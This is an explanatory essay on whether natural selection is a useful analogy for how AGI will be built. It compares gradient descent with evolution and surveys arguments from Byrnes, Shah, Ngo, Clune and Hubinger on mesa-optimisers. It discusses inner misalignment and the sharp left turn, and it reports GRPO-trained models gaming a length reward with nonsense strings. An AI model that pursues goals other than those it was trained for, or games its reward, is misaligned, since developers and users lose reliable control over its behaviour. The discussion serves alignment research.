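# Is evolution a useful analogy for how AGI will be created?

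## What does likening AGI to evolution claim?

The evolution analogy compares the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a person across a wide variety of tasks, to the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection produced the brain without anyone designing it, and AI developers also use an automatic process, training, to produce systems whose inner workings nobody wrote by hand. People draw conclusions from this likeness about how AGI will come about, how suddenly its abilities will grow and what goals it will have. These conclusions are separate, and people can easily end up defending one against an objection to another.

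### Brains and networks

An organism's genome is the full set of DNA instructions it inherits and can pass on. Genomes vary through mutation and the reshuffling of parents' genes, and variants that leave more descendants spread over many generations. An organism's inclusive genetic fitness is its success in passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Natural selection tends to raise this fitness without any plan. It affects the brain only indirectly, by changing the genome that steers how the brain grows and learns. The animal then learns for itself between birth and death.

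In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that people learn almost all their knowledge within a lifetime. He points out that the human genome is less than one gigabyte, only a fraction of which could encode knowledge, while the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, has more than 100 trillion synapses. Synapses are junctions between nerve cells, and changes at them store much of what an animal learns. Byrnes later conceded that the number of synapses is a poor measure of stored information, since synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store none, but he still thinks his conclusion holds even on very conservative assumptions.

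A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which usually start out random. Programmers choose a measure of error, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. A language model's first training stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, the system takes actions and receives reward according to a scoring rule, and the updates make well-rewarded actions more likely. The text in a language model's context window (the input it can take into account at once) produces temporary internal values, called activations. Through these, the model can pick up a task from a few examples even when its weights no longer change, which researchers call in-context learning.

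Byrnes illustrates what the two halves of the analogy have in common with a network trained by reinforcement learning to play the arcade game Pac-Man. The inner algorithm, as he calls it, takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs a sequence of moves. The outer algorithm, which probably involves gradient descent, edits the inner one so that it tends to improve. In the case of evolution, the brain is the inner algorithm, which takes in sensations and outputs movements, and natural selection is the outer algorithm, which edits the brain through the genome. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, where Byrnes finds perhaps the most explicit version of the analogy, uses a similar pair of terms, "base" and "mesa". He avoids them because he wants to discuss something broader.

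Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the goal a trained system pursues and the criterion its developers trained it on. The usual example is that people use contraception even though natural selection favoured traits that spread genes.

### Two ways to line up the parts

The analogy can pair two layers of biology with two layers of AI in more than one way, because each has more than two. A reader commenting on Byrnes's essay counted three in biology: evolution working on the genome, the brain developing and learning over the years, and the brain solving the task in front of it. In AI, the three layers are engineers writing code, the training run, and the trained model processing an input. Evolution corresponds to the engineers if the layers are matched in order, but to the training run if the AI layers are shifted up by one.

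Rohin Shah, who then worked at DeepMind and wrote the Alignment Newsletter, gave the shifted version in the same comments. He matched natural selection to the learning algorithm and the human brain to what the algorithm learns. He granted that the brain can itself be divided into a learning algorithm and the things people do, and that trained networks would probably differ from brains in this respect, but he did not think it mattered much. Others extend the analogy down another level, comparing a person's learning over a lifetime with what a language model does inside its context window.

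Byrnes prefers to match level by level, and calls his version "genome = code". The genome corresponds to the source code for training and running the Pac-Man player, a lifetime's learning to the training run, and the way an adult thinks and acts to the trained player. Evolution has no part in this analogy because engineers write the code instead.

| In biology | In AI, with training in evolution's place | In AI, with engineers in evolution's place ("genome = code") |
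|---|---|---|
| Natural selection over generations | The training run | Engineers writing and revising code |
| The genome | No separate counterpart | The source code |
| The evolved brain | The trained network | No separate counterpart |
| Learning within a lifetime | What the model does within its context window | The training run |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The model's answers, given what is in the window | The trained network at work |

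The trained Pac-Man player therefore resembles either a newborn's inherited brain or an adult's skills, depending on the reading. Another commenter wanted Byrnes to put evolution back in as an extra row at the top. The left side would show genomes competing over millions of generations, and the right side would show code libraries competing over thousands of days in the market and for researchers' esteem. Byrnes agreed with a related suggestion that automatically tuning an AGI's settings would parallel evolution in his own scheme, but he denied that such tuning would amount to designing the AGI.

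Which column fits better depends on which part of a machine one treats as its synapses. Byrnes chooses the weights. He and Shah were discussing GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose weights were edited in training roughly as learning edits synapses. On this view, GPT-3 responding to a prompt is more like a person understanding a banana hat the first time they see one, by quickly recombining ideas they already have. A person can do that without changing any synapses, but can't learn linear algebra that way. Shah called the comparison reasonable for GPT-3 but didn't think it had to hold for future systems. An AI with a large external memory, or a large internal state carried from step to step, could learn linear algebra without changing its weights. Its memory would then function as the synapses, its weights would be more like inborn wiring, and the process that set those weights would be more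 like evolution. So the right mapping may depend on the AI's design.

### Three claims under one name

The creation claim is that an automated search will do most of the work of designing AGI, as evolution did for the brain. If this is true, engineers will have a working general intelligence before they understand how it learns, and will have to work that out much as neuroscientists do with the brain. If the claim is false, they will know how it learns because they devised the method.

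The speed claim draws on the period after the human brain evolved, when human abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolution's standards. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Quintin Pope, 2023) sets out the argument before disputing it. In this argument, evolution was an outer process that built a much faster inner process in humans, and the gains from the inner process far exceeded what evolution had put in. By analogy, gradient descent will create a different process inside a network, which will gain abilities faster than gradient descent can add them. A "sharp left turn" is the predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly generalise in this way but its alignment does not.

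The analogy is also used to make a claim about misalignment, that trained systems may not want what their developers trained them for, just as humans do not aim at genetic fitness. One contributor to the discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* says the analogy was originally meant to show that selecting hard for success at something need not produce a creature that wants that thing. In this modest form, the claim needs only one clear counterexample to the assumption that selecting for a result always instils a desire for it, and humans are one. But a single case cannot show how often the desire fails to appear, or whether gradient descent is more or less prone to this failure than natural selection was.

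None of the three claims entails another. Gradient descent might design nearly everything in an AGI, and its abilities might still rise smoothly from one training run to the next. Engineers might write a learning algorithm line by line, understand exactly why it learns, and still see it quickly outpace them once it passed some threshold, or acquire goals they never chose. Byrnes expects the last of these, anticipating very difficult inner alignment problems even though he rejects the creation claim. The Alignment Newsletter of April 2021 summarises his scenario, which involves no evolution-like designer. People supply a reward function, and the system learns to estimate how much reward lies ahead. That estimate can differ from the reward for several reasons, one being that the same rewards in training are compatible with more than one such estimate.

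In an exchange with Byrnes, Shah separated two of the claims. He wrote that he had mostly been ignoring whether evolution was a good analogy, and that anyone who wanted to discuss it should first tell him what they were using it for. He thought it was a good analogy for how inner misalignment can arise, but not for how people make AGI, if that meant "we literally use natural selection to improve AI systems". Byrnes seemed to him to be arguing against the second use, and Shah said he probably agreed. Byrnes confirmed that his essay was only about how AGI is made.

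They agreed on less than this suggests. Byrnes replied that he was not sure what "literal natural selection" meant, and that he was lumping all outer algorithms together, whether evolutionary, gradient descent, or downhill simplex (an older numerical search method that needs no gradients). Shah had rejected the idea that developers will breed AI systems by something like mutation and survival. That idea is much narrower than the one Byrnes set out to refute, which covers ordinary neural network training. Earlier in the exchange, Shah had said that he liked the evolution analogy. He had also said that he expected abilities such as GPT-3's ability to learn from a few examples to be black boxes, produced by training, with workings nobody designed. This partly agrees with the creation claim as Byrnes defines it.

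### What the creation claim requires

Byrnes counts the analogy as correct about the making of AGI only if three conditions hold together.

1. Outer plus inner: people write and run an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, which searches automatically for an inner algorithm.
2. Outer as lead designer: the outer algorithm does the bulk of the real design work, settling what the inner algorithm fundamentally is and how it operates. Evolution did this for the brain from scratch.
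3. Inner as AGI: the inner algorithm is the AGI all by itself, and nobody has to keep the outer one running while it answers a question. A person faced with a hard question does not need to wait for a few generations of descendants to be born.

The lead-designer condition is the most demanding. Byrnes illustrates it with a trained system that internally uses reinforcement learning and tree search (looking ahead through branching sequences of possible moves) without its programmers knowing that it uses either. In his example, the programmers don't understand how the system learns. Being unable to follow what an algorithm of their own design had learned would not satisfy the condition, since Byrnes says he does not expect an AGI's thinking to be legible to humans.

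Without the lead-designer condition, the analogy would describe something like hyperparameter search. Engineers write a learning program but leave a few settings open, such as the number of layers in the network and the learning rate, which fixes how far each update moves the weights. A computer then tries many combinations and keeps the best. The search is the outer algorithm and the learning program is the inner one, which may run by itself afterwards. But a human designed the inner algorithm and can explain why it learns. Byrnes finds it entirely plausible that such searches will help make AGI, but he does not count that as support for the evolution analogy.

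If the inner-as-AGI condition fails, the maker is no longer separate from the thing made. Byrnes's example is human learning within a lifetime. The outer algorithm is the brain's innate way of learning, the inner one is the person's accumulated knowledge and habits, and the outer edits the inner every second. Someone holding a conversation keeps updating what she knows in order to follow it. Without that updating, her existing knowledge and habits would behave like an amnesiac. An AGI of this kind would learn things while working on a question and rely on them later in the same work. Byrnes calls this "intelligence via online learning" and thinks it likely. Evolution is a poor model for it, since evolution takes no part in a person's thinking.

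How hard it is to meet the inner-as-AGI condition depends partly on what counts as an AGI. Byrnes wants a system that can keep building new ideas on old ones without limit, and he doubted that GPT-3's activations could hold such a structure. Shah replied that he did not think humans met that standard, perhaps not even mathematicians, and certainly not without pen and paper. A model with fixed weights is closer to meeting Shah's looser standard.

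Byrnes describes a system that would meet all three conditions. Its training would have to give it extensive knowledge of the world and a way to extend that knowledge indefinitely, by principles its programmers did not understand and without further help from the outer algorithm. He doubts that engineers will build such a system, partly because there is less incentive for an inner algorithm to learn if it starts out knowing a great deal, and partly because the outer and inner algorithms would each have to solve the core problem of AGI, in quite different ways. But he calls this probably the weakest link in his case-by-case survey, and says that if engineers did build such a system, the evolution analogy would plausibly be sound.

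## How alike are gradient descent and natural selection?

Gradient descent and natural selection both make small improvements without a plan. Their equations also share a form, and one kind of search by mutation closely approximates gradient descent.

### The two update rules

In gradient descent, each weight in a network changes at every step by

Δθᵢ = −α · ∂L/∂θᵢ

Here θᵢ is one of the weights and Δθᵢ is the change in it. L is the loss, which measures error. The slope ∂L/∂θᵢ is how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. The learning rate α scales the change, and the minus sign points it in the direction that lowers the loss.

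Biologists need a rule for a whole population. The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, splits the change in a trait's average over one generation into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, such as its height, and z̄ is the population average. Relative fitness, w, is an individual's number of offspring divided by the average number. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive if taller individuals leave more offspring. Δz is the difference between a parent's value and its offspring's, and E is an average over the parents. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes between parent and offspring, such as mutations.

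Suppose half the individuals in a population have z = 0 and leave one offspring each, while the other half have z = 1 and leave three each. The relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5, the covariance is 0.25, and the average z rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If mutation lowered every offspring's value by 0.1, the second term would be −0.1 and the average would rise only to 0.65.

Lande's equation, which biologists use for the response to selection, keeps only the first term and handles several traits at once:

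Δz̄ = M f

Now z̄ is a list of average trait values, and f is a list of slopes, one for each trait. Each slope is how much relative fitness rises with that trait while the others stay the same. M is a covariance matrix, a table of how much each trait varies in the population and how much each pair of traits varies together. The example has one trait, with a variance of 0.25 and a slope of 1, so the answer is again 0.25.

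The update rules for gradient descent and natural selection both multiply a slope by something that sets the scale of the step. In gradient descent this is the learning rate, α, which is the same for every weight. In natural selection it is the existing variation in the population. If every giraffe had a neck of the same length, selection for longer necks would have no effect until mutation produced some variation.

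Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the shared form to most learning algorithms:

Δθ̄ = M f + b + ξ

The force f is usually the slope of performance, and the metric M rescales the step. The bias b covers other systematic pushes, such as the momentum that some training methods carry over from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise that averages zero. Lande's equation is the case with no b or ξ. As a population's variation shrinks towards zero, the slopes measured across its members approach ordinary gradients at a single point. In Newton's method, an optimisation technique, M comes from the curvature of the function. Frank notes that M arises naturally in biology, whereas the designer of an algorithm chooses it.

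This result is very general, which limits what it can show about AGI. Frank derives the law by rearranging the definition of a change in an average, and calls it "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, has the same form. Two processes can therefore both obey the law and still produce very different things.

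### When mutation imitates gradient descent

A closer connection holds under narrower conditions. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a very simple kind of evolution with a single network. Each round adds a small random number, with typical size σ, to every weight. The change stays if the loss falls, or with probability e^(−βΔL) if the loss rises by ΔL, where β controls how strict the test is.

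Every mutation is as likely as its mirror image, so the proposals have no preferred direction. The test rejects uphill moves more often, however, and this leaves an average movement downhill. When mutations are very small, the average change per round is

Δθᵢ = −(βσ²/2) · ∂L/∂θᵢ

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. A single run also contains random noise, which cancels only in an average over many runs from the same start. If the test rejects every change that raises the loss, the average movement still follows the gradient, but its length no longer depends on the slope's steepness. Whitelam and colleagues also saw the correspondence in simulations of shallow and deep networks with mutations of ordinary size.

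The proof assumes a fixed loss function and a fixed network design. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, in which networks in a population interact or their wiring mutates, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. Natural selection is much more like those schemes. Oly Sourbut worked out another set of conditions for equivalence, which *Genes did misalignment first* cites as a reason for comparing natural selection with gradient descent. His conditions also include a fixed measure of fitness. One critic objected that the noise in Sourbut's model differs from the noise in real training, which comes from using a random batch of examples at each step. Sourbut accepted this but thought it unimportant, since practical training methods depart from pure gradient descent in many ways.

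### The cost of searching blindly

Even where the average direction is the same, mutation is a very inefficient way to find it. Suppose a network has N weights and a mutation changes each by a random amount of typical size σ. By Pythagoras's theorem, the mutation's total length is about σ√N, but its component along any one direction, including the gradient, is typically only σ. So only about 1/√N of a mutation's length lies along the gradient, and half of all mutations point the wrong way. That fraction is about 1/1,000 for a network with a million weights and about 1/84,000 for one with seven billion, a modest size for a language model.

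Using a population recovers some of the efficiency lost by making random changes. In evolution strategies, a program makes K randomly altered copies of a network, scores each copy, and changes the original by a weighted average of the alterations, with more weight on those that scored better. The parts of the alterations that improve the score add up, while the other parts point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. This average is, up to a scaling factor, the covariance of score and alteration, which is also the selection term in the Price equation.

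The sideways movement then falls from about √N to about √(N/K) times the forward movement. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with 30 copies, a network with seven billion weights still moves about 15,000 units sideways for each unit forward. By the same formula, the sideways and forward movements would be equal if there were about as many copies as weights.

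The method can work despite this, because sideways movement does little harm where the loss surface is nearly flat in those directions. Dailey and colleagues found long stretches of training in which the original model kept improving even though almost every altered copy did worse than it did. The alterations are all nearly the same length, so curvature lowers the copies' scores by similar amounts, and the remaining differences still show which directions are better. Averaging then removes enough of the sideways movement for the step to help. When the researchers followed only the best of 30 copies, after shrinking its alteration to the size of a normal step, the model improved more slowly.

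Living populations have no program to compute such an average, and selection gives them little information to work with. If half of all offspring survive to breed, whether each one survives provides roughly one bit of information. The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated in 1961 that adaptive evolution adds about 0.29 bits to the genome per generation. In his 2003 textbook on information theory, the physicist David MacKay analysed a simple model of a genome with G sites. With mutation alone, the population gained at most about one bit per generation. With sexual recombination, which brings together good variants from different individuals, it could gain roughly √G bits, or about 10,000 for a genome of 100 million sites. Gradient descent computes a separate slope for every weight at each step. Much of the information in those slopes overlaps, so they can't be counted as one bit each, but they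 are far more specific than a count of survivors.

### Evolution strategies for language models

Given these odds, few people expected evolution strategies to work on large language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them instead of reinforcement learning to fine-tune pretrained models (train them further for a particular task). They altered all of a model's weights at once, scored only its final answers, and used a population of 30, whereas earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more.

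The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Across Qwen and Llama models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average. PPO and GRPO, reinforcement learning methods that use gradients, raised it by 17.9 and about 21 points. The smallest Qwen model reached 14.4% accuracy with evolution strategies, compared with 0.3% with either PPO or GRPO. In most cases, evolution strategies needed less than a fifth as many scored answers to match reinforcement learning. In a second test that rewarded short answers, models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols, while those trained with evolution strategies did not.

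A later check by another group was less favourable. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same implementation of evolution strategies on two small models and four tasks. GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight comparisons of peak accuracy:

| Task | Qwen 1.5B, evolution strategies | Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | Llama 1B, evolution strategies | Llama 1B, GRPO |
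|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0% | 56.4% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.4% | 80.4% | 55.2% | 53.8% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 59.1% | 63.2% | 32.2% | 35.6% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 15.2% | 18.2% | 5.6% | 5.9% |

Most of the gaps are small, but on Countdown, the task the original claim was based on, Llama did 22 points worse with evolution strategies. Abdi and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from the earlier ones because of different GRPO implementations, settings or evaluation methods.

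They also found that as the Qwen model trained on Countdown with evolution strategies, its accuracy on an older test of everyday reasoning fell by about 10%. The decline continued after its Countdown score had levelled off. With GRPO, accuracy on the older test stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. That fits the geometry, in which most of the movement is sideways, but results from one model and one older test are weak evidence about forgetting in general.

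Researchers disagree about how serious this drift is. *Hyper-ES* (2026) uses the same geometry to argue that direct evolution strategies are "ineffective and unstable" at the scale of language models. It instead searches a much smaller space, built from directions known to reduce the loss. Dailey and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the original experiment, conclude that large models tolerate a surprising amount of random change. The method's successes are evidence that it isn't ineffective, but the forgetting suggests that its drift does some harm.

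All of these experiments start from a model that gradient descent has already trained. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining, unlike fine-tuning, needs large populations. So the success with 30 copies shows that a mutation-based search can adjust a capable network, but it is weak evidence that such a search could produce one from random weights with a reasonable amount of compute.

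### Differences that remain

Evolution strategies leave out much of what happens in nature. In sexual species, recombination breaks up combinations of genes and makes new ones, while a training run usually has only one set of weights, with no others to recombine it with. Populations can also split into species that then adapt separately. The critic of Sourbut's model expected a population of networks to split quickly too, and to end up like many separate runs of gradient descent.

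Genetic drift, the change in gene frequencies due to luck in who survives and breeds, can eliminate a useful variant. Selection then cannot favour it until mutation produces it again. Training involves luck too, in the choice of examples, but it can still adjust the weights in any direction. What counts as success also changes more in nature, because predators, parasites and competitors evolve in response. Most training uses a fixed measure of error, though an AI that learns by playing against copies of itself faces opponents that change as it learns.

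The most important difference for the analogy is that gradient descent directly edits the weights that produce a network's behaviour, while an organism's life affects selection only through its reproductive success, which doesn't show which genes helped. Pope adds that whatever the animals learned is lost when their generation dies, and that selection only slightly changes the balance of traits. Evolution strategies fall in between, because they give each copy of a network a single score, as selection does, but then edit the network's weights.

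Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, stress that the genome encodes processes that cells carry out as the body develops, rather than a blueprint of the organism. A small genetic change can therefore have a large and organised effect. In one fruit fly experiment, changing the genes that regulate eye development produced fairly complete eye-like structures on the wings. Erden and Faltings compare gradient descent to a single round of selection, which starts with a large pool of random weights and strengthens the useful ones. Nothing then adds new variation to what the network has learned, and training it on something new tends to damage the old knowledge.

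### Does natural selection predict anything about networks?

One sceptic in an online debate complained that natural selection had never helped him predict how any training algorithm works, and asked whether the analogy predicts anything apart from doom. A defender answered with a list of parallels. Networks can fit their training examples too closely, much as species can become too specialised to live outside their niche. Networks trained on a new task often lose abilities needed for the old one, just as species in a new environment often lose structures they no longer need. Learning rates and mutation rates both work best at some middle value. Most networks have inputs that reliably fool them, much as most organisms have chemicals that poison them. Training a network to resist such inputs usually makes it somewhat worse overall, just as ordinary bacteria outcompete antibiotic-resistant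 ones where there is no antibiotic.

The sceptic replied that anyone can find parallels after the fact. He pointed out that the best learning rate usually falls during training, and he knew of no counterpart in evolution. The defender suggested one: more complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates per letter of DNA. The sceptic also thought the brain was a better guide, because it had inspired techniques such as convolutional networks for images, and he knew of none inspired by evolution. The defender thought this test was unfair, because people might be able to use evolution to predict general facts even if it didn't suggest any designs.

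The list shows that the analogy predicts more than doom, but the predictions are weak. Most would hold for almost any search that improves a complicated system in small steps, and few specify how large an effect will be or which methods will show it. For example, the analogy suggests that both kinds of search will cause forgetting, but in the experiment by Abdi and colleagues, only the evolutionary method did.

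The similarities between gradient descent and natural selection do not show whether engineers or a search process would design an AGI. That depends on which parts of the design engineers leave to the search, and the update rule does not determine this. Engineers could use the same evolution strategy to tune a few settings or to find the learning method itself, and only in the second case would the search produce most of the design.

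People also disagree about how much evolution itself had to design. In an answer to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes wrote that evolution mostly designs an algorithm for learning within a lifetime, by searching over things like the brain's architecture and its reward function. He contrasted this with a school of thought, associated with the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that considers such learning less important. If Byrnes is right, evolution's work corresponds to inventing a learning algorithm. When engineers pretrain a language model, they have already chosen the network's architecture and the rule that updates its weights, so gradient descent only has to find the weights. The creation claim is true only if those weights contain most of what makes the system intelligent, including its way of learning.

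## Why expect AGI to be found by search, as the brain was?

Training will put a way of thinking into a network's weights only if networks that think score better than networks that just react. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give reasons to expect thinking to score better on some tasks. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best one is an optimiser, but a bottle cap isn't, because its designer did the searching for a way to keep water in the bottle. If training produces an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser.

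### Why a search might produce a searcher

Hubinger and colleagues treat optimisation as a limited resource, measured in bits. A search supplies one bit each time it halves the set of remaining candidates. Training can use its bits to tune the network's rules in advance, or to build a search procedure that the network later runs on whatever task it is given. A few fixed rules are enough for tic-tac-toe. But if an environment contains many tasks that each need a different approach, the tuning has to be divided among all of them, whereas a search run during a task is used entirely on that task.

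Their toy model puts this in a formula:

x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

Training can supply P bits, and there are N tasks. The finished network supplies x bits of its own on each task, and building a network that can do so takes f(x) of the training bits. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning and have to cover all N tasks. The value of x that gives the most bits per task is x*.

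Suppose, purely for illustration, that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x².

| Number of tasks | Bits per task from tuning alone | Best x | Bits per task with that x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

An inner search helps little when a system is trained on two tasks, but with 200 tasks, training does best by putting all its optimization into that search. Hubinger and colleagues see the same pattern in nature. A plant can face a huge range of situations, so evolution can only give it simple responses. An animal with a nervous system can work out what to do from what is in front of it, and humans do this well even in places unlike any their ancestors knew.

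Their second argument is that a training process that favours short programs might produce a general maze solver even if it used only one long, complicated maze. A general procedure for solving mazes takes less space to write down than a list of every turn through that maze.

The toy model makes the case look stronger than it is. It assumes that each task needs a completely different approach, but real tasks overlap, so tuning for one often helps with others. Gradient descent also has to reach the search procedure through small improvements, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that much of such a procedure may have to be in place before it helps at all. They also note that evolution is under pressure to find compact designs because it has to work through the genome, while gradient descent has no such bottleneck.

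In 2019, developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it, and Hubinger and colleagues thought this favoured fixed habits over inner search. The balance has since shifted somewhat, because many language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This gives them more computation per question and somewhere to keep intermediate results, both of which Hubinger and colleagues associated with inner search. But the best chess and Go programs in 2019, which are among the clearest cases where search helps, used a tree search that programmers had written, guided by learned judgements about positions.

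The argument depends on the outer-plus-inner condition and part of the lead-designer condition, since training has to find the search procedure without help. It doesn't depend on the inner-as-AGI condition, because a maze solver can be an optimiser without being generally intelligent. Hubinger and colleagues put little weight on evolution itself. They call it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but don't expect it to live up to intense scrutiny.

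### What training already designs

The AI researcher Richard Ngo defended the analogy in a reply to *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He thought Byrnes was relying too much on what current networks look like, and saw no reason why a future inner algorithm could not change its own weights, as brains change their synapses. Ngo thought the analogy held because reinforcement learning shapes a network's high-level structure in roughly the way evolution shaped the brain's. Training might turn the first three layers into vision layers and a region elsewhere into a language module. He did not expect the inner algorithm to create this division of labour itself. He also expected training eventually to shape how the network updates its weights, through meta-learning (using one learning process to design or tune another).

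Ngo accepted that engineers might build in a few large modules, like the division between the neocortex and the rest of the brain. But he thought the trend was away from such modules, and that training would determine far more of the detail inside them, much as evolution determined the hundreds of regions found in most human brains. Byrnes guessed that specifying the connections between those regions takes hundreds or perhaps a few thousand bits. People could supply those bits by copying neuroanatomy, by trial and error, or with a modest automated search. If Byrnes is right, the structure Ngo points to is a small part of the design compared with the learning rule that operates in every region.

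Ngo's view depends mainly on the lead-designer condition. It needs only a relaxed form of the inner-as-AGI condition, in which the network may keep updating its weights as long as it uses a rule learned in training.

Byrnes had argued that nobody built aircraft by running an evolution-like search over designs, so AGI developers probably won't work that way either. Another reader objected that machine learning already relies on massive automated search, and that its inner algorithms had improved greatly while its outer ones had changed very little. Since no other field has this history, the reader argued, other fields may be a poor guide to what comes next. Byrnes accepted that machine learning researchers would think of using such a search, whereas people building flapping robots probably would not. But he thought the reader understated how much outer algorithms had changed, and gave the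 example of the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3.

This reply establishes the outer-plus-inner condition, which few people dispute, but leaves the other two open. The same reader's second point bears on those two. GPT-3 can read a thousand-word article and then answer questions about it without any change to its weights, so by Byrnes's own description it seems to be a learning algorithm, and training found it. The reader thought that if the definition excluded cases like this, it would admit only algorithms that people understand, and it would then be unsurprising that people had designed all of them.

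### "Grown, not crafted"

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe modern AIs as "grown, not crafted", meaning that engineers build the training process but do not design what comes out of it. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist similarly claims that gradient descent does all the object-level engineering. He argues that recent progress has come from better general-purpose optimisation and more computing power, and that people understand cognition no better than before.

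The optimist answers by citing residual connections, which let signals skip some of a network's layers. Very deep networks were hard to train because the slope of their loss surfaces changed erratically from place to place. The shorter paths make the slope change more smoothly. She considers this a proper engineering explanation of why one design works better than another. The pessimist replies that this kind of knowledge makes it easier to reach general intelligence by brute force, but that it doesn't explain what program the updates are building inside the network.

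The optimist and the pessimist can both be right, because the optimist is describing the training process and the pessimist its product. An opaque product isn't enough to establish the creation claim, since Byrnes also expects one from a learning rule that people designed. The phrase "grown, not crafted" therefore supports the lead-designer condition only if training produces the system's way of learning as well as its knowledge. The phrase has no bearing on the inner-as-AGI condition, since a system whose training never stopped would still be grown.

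In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described pretraining as a crude stand-in for evolution, a practical way to give a network the kind of starting point that evolution gives an animal. Later training then corresponds to learning within a lifetime. The comparison needs the lead-designer condition for whatever counts as inborn ability, but not the inner-as-AGI condition, because a starting point can require a great deal of further training. The comparison is looser if Byrnes is right that people learn almost everything after birth, because evolution then supplies a way of learning and very little knowledge, while pretraining supplies an enormous amount of knowledge.

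### Searching for the learner itself

In *AI-GAs*, Jeff Clune (2019) proposes automating the design of AGI. He argues that most AI researchers follow a "manual" path, in which they first discover the building blocks of intelligence, such as attention and memory, and must then combine dozens or hundreds of them. Blocks that work well separately may not work together, and he thinks assembling them might take a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would instead discover and combine the blocks itself, by searching for network architectures, learning algorithms, and environments in which the systems learn.

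One way to search for a learning algorithm uses a recurrent network, whose activations carry information from one step to the next. An outer algorithm trains the network on many tasks that each require learning. The weights stay fixed during a task, so the network can improve at it only by changing its activations. The outer algorithm therefore favours weights that make the activations carry out a good learning procedure. Clune likes how this resembles evolution producing brains that learn, and notes that the outer algorithm doesn't have to be evolutionary.

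Clune expects environments to be the hardest part. Systems that play against themselves get steadily tougher opponents, but practising Go will never produce one that can drive or write poetry. Rewarding intelligence directly would not work at the start. An IQ test can't guide a search that begins with bacteria, because they would all fail it equally. Even when a score gives guidance, it can lead a search to a dead end. He suggests that an algorithm should learn to generate the environments and present them in an order that suits the learner's current abilities.

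Clune's main evidence is the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand, then designed features such as edge detectors and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they trained whole systems from data, which worked better. Clune expects that the machinery of learning will also come to be learned rather than designed by hand. He thinks an AI-GA is more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, though he is very uncertain.

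Clune's proposal depends on all three conditions, and he accepts that the result would probably be a machine whose workings nobody understands. His example from vision supports only a weaker conclusion, because learned features replaced designed ones but people still chose the update rule and the type of network. Clune also mentions automatic searches for network architectures that had recently beaten human designs, but those searches chose an arrangement of parts and did not change the learning rule.

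### Two readings of the Bitter Lesson

Clune also appeals to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that can use more and more computation have tended, in the long run, to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Clune takes this as support for expecting search to find AGI, because a search for learning algorithms can use almost any amount of computation. One of Byrnes's critics complained that his essay hadn't dealt with Sutton's lesson or Clune's arguments.

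Byrnes saw no conflict, because he reads Sutton as warning against writing facts about the world into a program, such as that tyres are black or that the queen is a valuable chess piece. On this reading, a program should learn such facts from data, but people can still write the learning program. He said every positive example in Sutton's essay is a learning algorithm written by humans. He also asked whether his critic regarded the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer as a step in the wrong direction, since it is a case of people inventing a better way to learn.

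The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* interprets the lesson similarly and cites Sutton's example of computer chess, where programs that searched through possible moves beat programs that tried to encode what grandmasters know. The example makes Byrnes's remark slightly too strong, since that kind of search isn't learning, but people still wrote the search algorithms. But Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, evaluated positions with roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on deep knowledge of chess. He agrees with Sutton that Deep Blue was a triumph of massive search, but thinks it was also a triumph of expert knowledge.

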